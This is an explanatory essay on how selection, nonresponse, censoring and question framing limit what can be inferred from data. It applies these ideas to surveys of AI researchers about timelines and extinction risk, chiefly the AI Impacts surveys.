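# How limits of data collection constrain what can be inferred in AI forecasting

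## Background: how the way data were collected limits what they show

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on figures from surveys of researchers, scores on test tasks, trials in which people work with and without an AI system, and reports from the companies that build such systems. Each of these ways of collecting data can record some things and not others. Many people ignore survey invitations, test tasks only go up to a certain length, and a company that publishes one number may withhold another. Statisticians, econometricians and philosophers have worked out how such limits affect what can be concluded, mostly using examples unrelated to AI.

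The *target quantity* is the fact about the world that researchers want to estimate, such as the share of a country's voters who favour a candidate. The *collection process* is everything that determines which observations enter the record and in what form, and it usually has several steps. A telephone poll may start with randomly drawn numbers, but a pollster who wants one region has to pick numbers by area code, which misses people who have moved, and most people who are called never take part. *Selection* means that some cases are more likely than others to enter the data, and *nonresponse* is selection that arises because invited people do not answer. Bradley (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples*, reports that the response rate to the Pew Research Center's telephone surveys in the United States fell from 37% in 1997 to 6% in 2018.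 Bradley argues that because the random draw is only one step, every survey has some selection bias, and the important questions are how much it has and whether anyone can correct for it.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain however large the sample became. The margin of error that newspapers print beside a poll covers only the imprecision. Manski thinks the identification problem is often larger.

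### The central rule, and a fishing net

To compare hypotheses, a statistician asks how probable each of them makes the evidence. The limits of collection enter through the word "evidence". What the statistician has learned is that this process recorded these values, which is a bigger fact than the values alone. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then reads:

P(H, given the recorded data) ∝ P(H) × P(these data and their being recorded, given H)

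Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis H before the data come in (the prior), and the left side is the probability of H afterwards (the posterior). The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the statistician works out the right side for every hypothesis and then rescales the results to add up to one.

A parable by the physicist Arthur Eddington shows why an analysis must include how the data were recorded. In his text, reproduced by the mathematics history archive MacTutor, an ichthyologist casts a net, surveys his catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The catch stands for the knowledge that makes up physics, and the net for the senses and intellect used to obtain it. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls this an observation selection effect, a distortion caused by the means of observing.

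An ichthyologist's net lets every small fish escape, and he keeps fishing until he has caught 100 fish, all of them large. He wants to know whether no small fish exist or half of all fish are small. If he ignores the net, he will reason that, were half of all fish small, each catch would have had an even chance of being large. The probability of 100 large fish in a row would then be about 8 in 10³¹, so he will reject that hypothesis. But the net was certain to bring up 100 large fish under either hypothesis. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, and his priors should stay the same, even if he catches a million fish.

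Now suppose the net keeps one in ten small fish and every large one. If half the fish are small, the net keeps one small fish for every ten large ones, so each fish in the catch is large with probability 10/11. The probability that all 100 fish in a catch are large is then (10/11)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00007. If there are no small fish, that probability is still 1. The same catch, which didn't favour either hypothesis in the previous case, now favours "no small fish" by almost 14,000 to 1.

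That result depends on his knowing what share of small fish the net holds. If it holds only one in a hundred, the probability of the same catch under the half-small hypothesis is 0.37, and if it holds one in a thousand, the probability is 0.90. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the net holds one small fish in ten and that it holds none. The probability of the catch under the half-small hypothesis is then the average of 0.00007 and 1, or about one half, so the evidence favours "no small fish" by only 2 to 1. As long as every fish he lands is large, more fishing with the same net will never raise that ratio. He would learn far more by putting some small fish in the net and counting how many stay.

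### Three kinds of missing data

Working through the collection process every time is laborious, so analysts want to know when they may leave it out. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave the conditions. They follow from the central rule. The data consist of the observed values together with the pattern of gaps, and the probability of both under a hypothesis is a sum over everything that the missing values might have been:

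P(observed values and gaps, given H) = sum over possible missing values of P(observed and missing values, given H) × P(gaps, given observed and missing values)

If the last factor is the same whatever the missing values were, it comes out of the sum, and what remains is the ordinary probability of the observed values. If, besides, the parameters that govern the gaps are distinct from the ones under study, the factor cancels when the statistician compares hypotheses. The process has dropped out of the calculation, and for Bayesian and likelihood-based inference the analyst may ignore it. (Methods that judge an estimate by its behaviour over repeated samples need a further condition in Rubin's account.)

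The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses a weighing scale to illustrate three kinds of missing data. Data are *missing completely at random* when every case has the same chance of being missing, as when the scale's batteries run out. Data are *missing at random* when the chance is the same within groups that the analyst can observe, as when the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one and someone recorded the surface. Data are *missing not at random* when the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after the analyst has allowed for everything observed, as when the scale fails more often under heavy objects.

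The term "missing at random" is misleading because it includes data whose gaps follow a strong pattern, as long as recorded information explains that pattern. In an imaginary town, half the people are young and half are old, and 60% of the young and 30% of the old want a new tram line, so overall support is 45%. If 10% of the young and 40% of the old answer a survey, the old are overrepresented and the raw result is 36%. If the people who answered resemble those of the same age who did not, the analyst can recover the 45% figure by weighting each age group by its share of the population.

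Suppose instead that within each age group the supporters of the tram are half as likely to answer as its opponents. The survey then finds support of about 43% among the young and 18% among the old, and the correct weights produce 30%, which is fifteen points too low. The replies look exactly as they would in a town where support really was 43% and 18% and gaps were random within age groups. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, therefore describes missing at random as a non-refutable assumption, meaning that no pattern in the recorded data could contradict it. Evidence for or against it has to come from outside those data, for example from a follow-up study of people who did not answer the first time. Where no such evidence exists, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends what-if analyses, in which the analyst varies the assumption and measures how much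 the result changes.

### Censoring and truncation

Gaps in data often come from a limit on size. Under *censoring*, a case enters the record, but its value is known only to lie above or below the limit. For example, if a bathroom scale stops at 150 kilograms, a heavier person is recorded as "150 or more". Under *truncation*, cases beyond the limit never enter the data, and their number is unknown. Someone who measures the riders on a fairground ride with a minimum height will not see the shorter children or learn how many the attendant turned away. Babu (2010), in *Selection Biases*, makes the same distinction in astronomy, where an instrument detects a censored object without measuring it fully, but a star too faint for the telescope is missing from the catalogue.

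Data with a known limit can still give a good estimate if the model accounts for that limit. *Understanding truncation and censoring* (2016), a tutorial from the statistical software maker Stata, simulates the heights of military recruits from a population with a mean of 65 inches and a standard deviation of 3.5, then drops everyone below a minimum of 64. The plain average of the remaining 2,200 men is 67.2, and its 95% confidence interval (67.1 to 67.3) is more than two inches above the true mean. A model that includes the cut-off gives a mean of 64.98 and a standard deviation of 3.51. Its confidence interval for the mean, 64.5 to 65.5, is more than five times as wide but contains the true mean. In the tutorial's censored example, an instrument cannot measure nicotine below a certain level, so 588 of 10,000 readings are recorded at that limit. The plain average is only slightly off, and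 a model that allows for the censoring removes nearly all of the error.

Both repairs rely on knowing where the limit lies and that the values beyond it follow a bell curve, neither of which can be learned from the data. The programmer of a simulation knows both, but in real research the shape beyond the limit is a guess. The more of the distribution is beyond the limit, the more the answer depends on that guess.

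Some conclusions require no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose 100 runners start a race and the clock stops after an hour. If 40 are still running, the median time (the time that half the field beats) is known exactly, because the middle runners have already finished. The organisers can put only a lower limit on the mean, because the remaining 40 might need another minute or another day. If 60 are still running, the median also has only a *one-sided bound* of at least an hour. The strongest AI models are in something like the position of those 60 runners on the suite of timed tasks used by the evaluation organisation METR. Truncation loses more information. If the organisers publish only the finishers' times, a reader cannot tell whether ten others started or a thousand, and the median of the published times is only a lower bound on the median for the whole field.

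Censoring and truncation are easy to confuse because the same methods sometimes work for both. The note *Censoring and truncation* (2007), in *American Statistician*, contrasts simple models of each to show where the similarity ends and an analyst has to use the properties specific to one or the other.

### Worst-case bounds

When a study asks a yes-or-no question and some people do not answer, there is a way to see exactly how much the answers establish. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has built much of his work on it. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who say yes, and u the share of nonrespondents who would have said yes. The share in the whole population is the average of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

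true share = r × p + (1 − r) × u

A large enough random sample fixes r and p. It contains nothing about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting u first to 0 and then to 1 gives the *worst-case bounds*, the range left for a quantity when nobody assumes anything about the missing data:

r × p ≤ true share ≤ r × p + (1 − r)

The distance between the bounds is the nonresponse rate, 1 − r, whatever the sample size. If 60% of invitees respond and 70% of them say yes, the true share is between 42% and 82%. If only 10% respond, the same 70% gives a range from 7% to 97%. If more than half don't respond, the bounds on the median cover every possible answer, because the missing answers could all be at either extreme. This applies to surveys of AI researchers, which ask for dates and which most invitees don't answer.

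In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) apply the method to a summer 2024 *New York Times*/Siena College poll on the American presidential election. The pollsters placed more than 190,000 calls to more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump over Joe Biden. The customary margin of sampling error is 2.5 points either way. Dominitz and Manski replace it with a total margin of error, the square root of the largest mean squared error that the assumptions allow. This measure includes possible bias from nonresponse as well as random sampling error. For each assumption, they report the midpoint of the range it allows.

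| Assumption about the nonrespondents | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| They favour the candidates exactly as respondents do | 54.4% | 1.3 points |
| Between 0 and 10 points fewer of them favour Trump | 49.5% | 5.1 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them favour Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |

Every row uses the same 1,532 interviews. The results range from a confident lead to total ignorance only because the rows make different assumptions about the 98.6% who did not take part. Weighting by age, sex or education does not remove the need for such assumptions. Dominitz and Manski show that weights narrow the bounds only if one also assumes a link between respondents and nonrespondents within each group.

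Narrower bounds require stronger assumptions, which make the inference less credible. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The recorded answers can contradict an assumption about the whole population, but not one about the nonrespondents alone, such as "at least 30% of them favour Trump". For example, if 60% of people respond and 70% of them say yes, overall support must be at least 42%, which rules out an assumption that it is 20%.

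The bottom row of the table matters only if nearly all nonrespondents could back one candidate, and a working pollster will object that nobody believes this is possible. The record of past polls supports that objection up to a point. Bradley notes that the better pollsters were highly accurate in the American elections of 2022, despite response rates that make the worst-case bounds almost useless. She also lists polling failures in the British referendum and American presidential election of 2016, the Australian election of 2019, and the American elections of 2020, when polls again overstated support for the Democrats. This record provides outside evidence about u. Each vote count shows how far respondents differed from everybody else, so a pollster can use the size of past errors to defend assuming a difference of a few points. The same assumption is much harder to defend in a survey about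 something that no one ever counts, because there are no known past errors to check it against.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Limits on data collection also affect what can be inferred from finding nothing. Before a search, the probability that a thing exists is the average of the probabilities the searcher would hold after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If success would raise the probability, failure must therefore lower it, so the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence conflicts with probability theory when taken literally. An essay on the website Read the Sequences applies this reasoning to Earl Warren, who argued during the Second World War that the lack of sabotage was no reassurance and that Americans were being lulled into a false sense of security. A hidden fifth column might well have held back for a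 time, but a lack of sabotage was even more likely if there was no fifth column. The lack of sabotage was therefore evidence against a fifth column, though perhaps only weak evidence.

How much it counts depends on the search. Let s be the probability that the search finds the thing if it exists, and f the probability of a false alarm if it does not. After a search that finds nothing,

odds that it exists = earlier odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

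If a thing is as likely to exist as not, and a search for it can't give a false alarm, the effect of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it existed. If that chance was 95%, finding nothing lowers the probability that the thing exists from 50% to just under 5%. If it was 5%, the probability falls only to 49%. Absence of evidence is therefore strong evidence of absence when the search would probably have found the thing. Sober charitably reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as the claim that absence of evidence is typically not *very much* evidence of absence.

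Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, argues instead that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence, because objective evidence requires objective likelihoods. A searcher who does not know s can still guess it and calculate a conclusion, but a colleague with a different guess will draw a different conclusion from the same empty result, and the result cannot show which of them is right. The ichthyologist with the unfamiliar net has this problem. For his 100 fish, s is 0 if the net lets every small fish through and 0.99993 if it holds one small fish in ten.

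Several weak searches can together be informative if they are independent. Twenty independent searches, each with a 5% chance of finding something that exists, would all miss it only 36% of the time. Repeating a search doesn't help when every attempt has the same limitation. For example, twenty casts of a net that can't hold small fish provide no more evidence about whether small fish are present than one cast does.

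### Four results of knowing a limit

Someone who learns how a process limited its data may find that the limit is harmless. The dead batteries only reduced precision somewhat, and the analyst can correct for the uneven response of young and old by applying the right weights. A limit can also be harmless for one quantity but not for another. In the race where 40 runners were still on the course, the analyst could compute the exact median but not the exact mean.

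In other cases, the analyst knows which side of the limit the missing values lie on but not how far beyond it. The estimate then becomes a one-sided bound. For example, a finding of "at least an hour" rules out every shorter time but doesn't support any particular longer one.

When missing values could raise or lower an estimate but must fall within known limits, the data support only a range of estimates. Its width depends on how much data is missing and what the analyst assumes about it, and a range narrowed by an assumption is only as credible as that assumption.

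The fourth possibility is that the data support no inference at all. An ichthyologist whose net can't hold small fish learns nothing from his catch about whether they exist. In other cases the data support an inference, but a very weak one. On their own, the answers to the 2024 poll show only that Trump's share was between 0.8% and 99.4%.

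## Surveys of AI researchers: who answers and how the question is put

Before there were large surveys of AI researchers, people estimated when human-level AI might arrive by collecting published predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). The predictions most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were much like non-experts'. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, later re-analysed the collection and argued that predictions of early dates are more likely to be published.

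Someone who expects machines to match people within twenty years has a reason to write a book about it, and is more likely to do so than someone who expects it in three centuries or has no idea. Researchers who think the problem can be solved are also more likely to work on it. The absence of everyone else is a form of truncation, but it has no sharp cut-off, so an analyst can't correct for it with the method that worked for the recruits with a minimum height. Published dates are probably earlier than the dates most researchers would give, but the collection contains no data on how much earlier.

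Collections of public statements are still being published. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research conducted with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about half and another at no less than 10%. Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that those who agreed to be interviewed were mostly people with something to say and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some people inside the laboratories hold such views, but they can't be used to estimate how common those views are.

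Self-selection may have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers at Harvard University asked the audience of an event about AI risk a question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but the audience also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered a slightly altered question more than two years later.

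Sending a survey to a fixed list of people removes part of the problem, because a researcher who predicts a late date or none receives the same invitation as an enthusiast. The choice of list still matters, because people who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence probably think it more achievable than their colleagues do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that one early survey took place at such a conference in 2009. Another, in 2012, combined the 100 most cited authors in AI with the members of a Greek AI association and the participants of three conferences, two of them also on artificial general intelligence.

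### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading venues. For the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to every author from six venues (five conferences and a journal) whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people in all. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers offered $50 and sent an advance notice and many reminders. 2,778 people took part. About 15% of those contacted entered at least one answer, and 14% reached the last question.

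To keep the survey short, the organisers showed most respondents a random subset of the questions. Their answers to the other questions are missing completely at random, which makes each result less precise but does not bias it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The main question is about *high-level machine intelligence*, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate question is about *full automation of labor*, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents estimate when each will be feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it.

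Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The "50% date" is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date, high-level machine intelligence | 50% date, full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
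| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%) and removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

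The answers were therefore 21 months old when they appeared, and 2042 is a date that researchers gave at the end of 2024. Two findings suggest that the same people would now name an earlier year. The date for high-level machine intelligence had moved earlier in every round. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. Neither finding shows how much earlier the new date would be, though, and the date for full automation of labor once moved 28 years later between two rounds. The delay does not affect comparisons with earlier rounds, such as how opinion changed between 2023 and 2024.

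In a more recent but much smaller survey, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026) reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Even if Cybernews had drawn the researchers at random, the margin of sampling error would be more than nine percentage points either way.

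### What the missing 85% could change

Between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. At a round 40%, and with a response rate of 15%, these respondents make up 6% of everyone invited. The share of all invitees who hold this view could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if no nonrespondents share it, to 91%, if all of them do. With 85% of the answers missing, the median date among all invitees could be any year, or never.

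No one believes that the worried share is at either extreme, so the disagreement is about how strongly a researcher's opinion affects the decision to answer. Suppose that worried researchers are k times as likely to answer as the others, and that a share p of respondents is worried. Then

share of all invitees who are worried = p / (p + k × (1 − p))

If 40% of respondents are worried, and worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, then about 18% of all the researchers invited are worried (0.40 / 2.20). For the overall response rate to be 15%, about 33% of worried researchers and 11% of the others must have answered.

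In January 2024, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued under the post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* over whether an effect that large is plausible. One commenter, who had experience running surveys, thought that researchers who don't care about AI risk might never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. The commenter noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and concluded that the results should hardly change anyone's view of what AI researchers think.

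Another commenter asked how large the bias could be. The commenter suggested that the critic might have something like a threefold effect in mind, but found that implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, so worried researchers had no obvious reason to respond so much more often than others. The largest differences in response rate that the organisers had found between groups, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5-fold. An effect of that size in either direction would put the true share between roughly 30% and 50%.

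Neither side had data on the opinions of people who did not answer. The 1.5-fold figure is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on traits like seniority, and opinions about a survey's subject could affect participation more than seniority does. The size of that difference depends on whether invitees could guess the subject, and AI Impacts has some evidence about whether they could.

Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. If questions about extinction had put people off, more would have left when those questions appeared. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and of the pages they could see, only the third mentioned extinction. Very little bias can therefore have arisen after people opened the survey, and almost all the people who didn't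 respond never opened it.

Invitees could have recognised the survey's organisers. In 2022 Grace varied the logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI. Every combination drew a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

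The organisers also looked up demographic details of many nonrespondents. Women answered at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia answered at 84% of the average rate. As a group they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would shift the results toward earlier dates and higher probabilities of these outcomes. An analyst can correct for both differences by weighting the responses if the people who answered resemble the nonrespondents in their group.

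Perhaps the strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. So AI safety enthusiasts, who are probably more likely to take part, cannot be the reason the median is 5%. But the comparison includes only people who answered, so even the low-interest group leaves out researchers who find the topic silly and delete the email.

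The larger the share of respondents who gave 5% or more, the more selection the claim of "a median of at least 5%" can withstand. If invitees who would give 5% or more were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the others, the median among all invitees is still at least 5% as long as at least 60% of respondents gave 5% or more. If they were three times as likely to respond, that share must be at least 75%.

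The 2024 round included a link through which people who declined could explain why. Of the tens of thousands of people contacted, twelve did so, which is too few to support an estimate. Two of the twelve objected to the likely consequences of such research. Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some invitees much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents hold different opinions. She told the forum's critic that offering $100 in an earlier round had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

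### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that makes clear why a large number of replies offers little protection. It applies to any average computed from part of a population. Let f be the fraction of the population that answers, σ the standard deviation of the opinion across the whole population, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the correlation across that population between answering and holding the opinion. Then

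error of the respondents' average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The formula is exact and can be derived from a covariance. Let R equal 1 for invitees who answered and 0 for the rest, and let Y equal 1 for invitees who are worried and 0 for the rest. The covariance of R and Y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of R × Y is f times the worried share among respondents, because everyone else contributes zero. The product of the averages is f times the worried share among all invitees. The covariance is therefore f times the error. It also equals ρ times the standard deviations of R and Y, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

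In the 2023 survey, f is 0.15, so the middle term is 2.38. For a share near 40%, σ is about 0.49. If ρ is 0.05, which most researchers would call a negligible correlation, the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.49, or about 6 percentage points. The standard sampling error for 2,778 people is about 1 point. A random sample with full response would need only about 70 people for a typical error of 6 points.

The identity also shows what each side in the forum dispute assumed. If 40% of respondents are worried and 15% of invitees answer, the possibilities are as follows.

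| Worried researchers' chance of answering, compared with others' | Worried share among all invitees | Correlation between answering and being worried |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds as high | 50% | −0.08 |
| The same | 40% | 0 |
| 1.5 times as high | 31% | 0.08 |
| Twice as high | 25% | 0.15 |
| Three times as high | 18% | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.24 would be high for an opinion that the invitation never mentioned, which is a reason to doubt a threefold effect. But the replies are consistent with every row of the table, and even the small correlations there produce errors several times larger than the sampling error. If selection by opinion is no stronger than selection by seniority or sector, it is fair to read the 2023 figure as "something like 30% to 50%".

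### Two questions about the same event

Question wording would matter even if everyone replied. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by wording that should not matter logically. AI Impacts measures such effects by giving different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. The groups went through the same selection process, so even at a response rate of 15%, a difference between their answers comes from the questions and not from who took part.

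The largest effect is in the last two columns of the first table, where the 50% date in 2023 was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post, points out that Grace meant "task" broadly enough to include whole occupations. The date for all tasks should therefore be no earlier than the date for all occupations, but in the answers it is 69 years earlier.

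Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who got the question about occupations had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years, and according to Portfolio the organisers again had no clear explanation.

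Most people who quote a date from these surveys quote the earlier one, for high-level machine intelligence. When AI Impacts first announced the 2022 results, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), it gave only that date and added that leaving out the other question was a source of bias.

Answers also depend on what respondents have to fill in. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. In 2023 the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away (2040) in the first group and 34 years away (2057) in the second. AI Impacts pooled the two to get its published date of 2047.

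The fixed-years version also has a ceiling. If a respondent gives a 30% chance within 50 years, the answer is censored, because it shows only that their 50% point is more than 50 years away. The exact year then comes from the gamma curve. A date like 2116 is 93 years after the survey, so for respondents given fixed years it depends heavily on the curve's shape.

Probabilities of extinction may be even more sensitive. Grace cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace says that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this only once, and that nobody has shown which answers are more reliable. She also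 argues that respondents who mean a tiny number but feel they must enter a whole percentage would choose 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good argument against the idea that respondents merely rounded up, but it is weaker if the examples made people think about the question differently.

### Rounds, rankings and dates

A bias that stays the same from one survey to the next largely drops out when an analyst compares them. Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' page on the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the 13-year shift toward an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence between 2022 and 2023 can't be a framing effect. The list of invitees did change, from two venues to six, but respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions. Among respondents who received fixed probabilities, the shift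 was far larger than chance would explain. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, sooner than the 37 years expected by the pooled sample of 2022. The date for full automation of labor also moved earlier. These results are good evidence that the kind of researcher who answers such surveys changed their mind during that year.

The change from 2023 to 2024 needs more caution, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. If the correlation in Meng's identity stayed at 0.05, the error in a share near 40% would have grown only from about 6 points to about 7. The larger risk is that the correlation itself changed. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median rose from 5% to 10%. Suppose the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose from 40% to 50%. For selection alone to produce this increase, worried researchers'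 likelihood of responding, relative to that of other researchers, would have had to become 1.5 times what it was a year earlier. That change would be as large as the biggest difference in response rates between demographic groups, so a real change of opinion is the more likely explanation.

Whether researchers' timelines shortened between 2016 and 2023 depends on the question. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 14 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one, but respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower milestones that appeared in both.

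When a survey follows the same people over time, some may drop out but no one new can join, so newcomers can't explain a change in the group's views. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) tried this in 2019 with a survey of 296 researchers that recontacted respondents from 2016. However, people who answer twice are an even more select group than people who answer once.

Rankings also hold up fairly well. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. If people concerned about an item were three times as likely to answer as those who were not, the 83% would fall to 62% and the 46% to 22%, but their order would not change. The order would be reversed only if the tendency of concerned people to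 answer were almost six times as strong for false information as for badly set goals. A factor of about 1.5 would be enough to reverse the top two items, so we cannot tell from the surveys which of them researchers worry about more.

Dates are the survey's weakest results. Changing the question moves them by more than half a century, and changing the format moves them by 17 years. Nonresponse adds further error. Researchers with first degrees in Asia answered less often and expected earlier dates. The organisers also think that staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented, since these companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its list. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, found academics more sceptical than laboratory researchers about explosive growth in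 AI. If laboratory researchers also expect high-level machine intelligence earlier, both gaps make the published date of 2042 later than the one a complete survey would have produced from the same question. However, 25 interviews about a related subject are weak evidence for that assumption, and unmeasured biases could make the published date too early.

### Should anyone ask researchers for forecasts?

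These surveys are designed to measure what AI researchers believe. Readers usually want to know when machines will reach a certain level of ability or how dangerous they will be. Even a perfect survey of opinion can answer those questions only if researchers can forecast such things.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future. In their view, asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that an organisation concerned with existential risk runs the survey.

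In their own survey in the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10% and misinformation with 9%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

Both sets of results can be true, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% and still worry most about fraud or fake news, which are already happening. The open question recorded only each person's first choice, and many respondents named something that no list of probabilities would have included, such as hype or the public's misunderstanding of AI. The 3% figure therefore doesn't measure how many researchers take extinction seriously. The two surveys broadly agree on the order of concerns,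 since respondents to AI Impacts' survey also put misinformation well ahead of uncontrolled AI.

The newer survey also has a nonresponse problem. The team invited 99,516 preprint authors, offered no payment, and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. About 5.3% of invitees finished it, and the final analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. Grace contrasts a 4% response rate for this survey with 15% for hers, but her figure counts everyone who entered any answer. With similar definitions, roughly 15% of invitees started her survey and 14% finished it, compared with 7.6% and 5.3% for the newer one. Her response rate was still two to three times as high.

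Grace accepts much of the criticism about forecasting. She writes that experts' predictions are inconsistent across framings and vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate. But she argues that the answers are useful even if they are poor forecasts. They can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This holds even under the worst-case bounds, because at least 6% of the invitees in the example gave a 10% chance or more. She adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

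That last argument is harder to check than the first. Todd found that over the past 18 months AI experts predicted better than superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, though both groups underestimated the pace of progress. This supports asking researchers about the near future, but it is weak evidence of their skill at predicting events decades away. Nobody will be able to score the 2042 date for years. Forecasting groups such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel therefore also ask for shorter-range predictions, which can be checked sooner.

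## Forecasting panels and platforms: what was asked and which questions get scored

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panel members receive new questions about once a month, some of which have answers within a year or two. Researchers can therefore track how each member's views change and eventually measure each member's accuracy.

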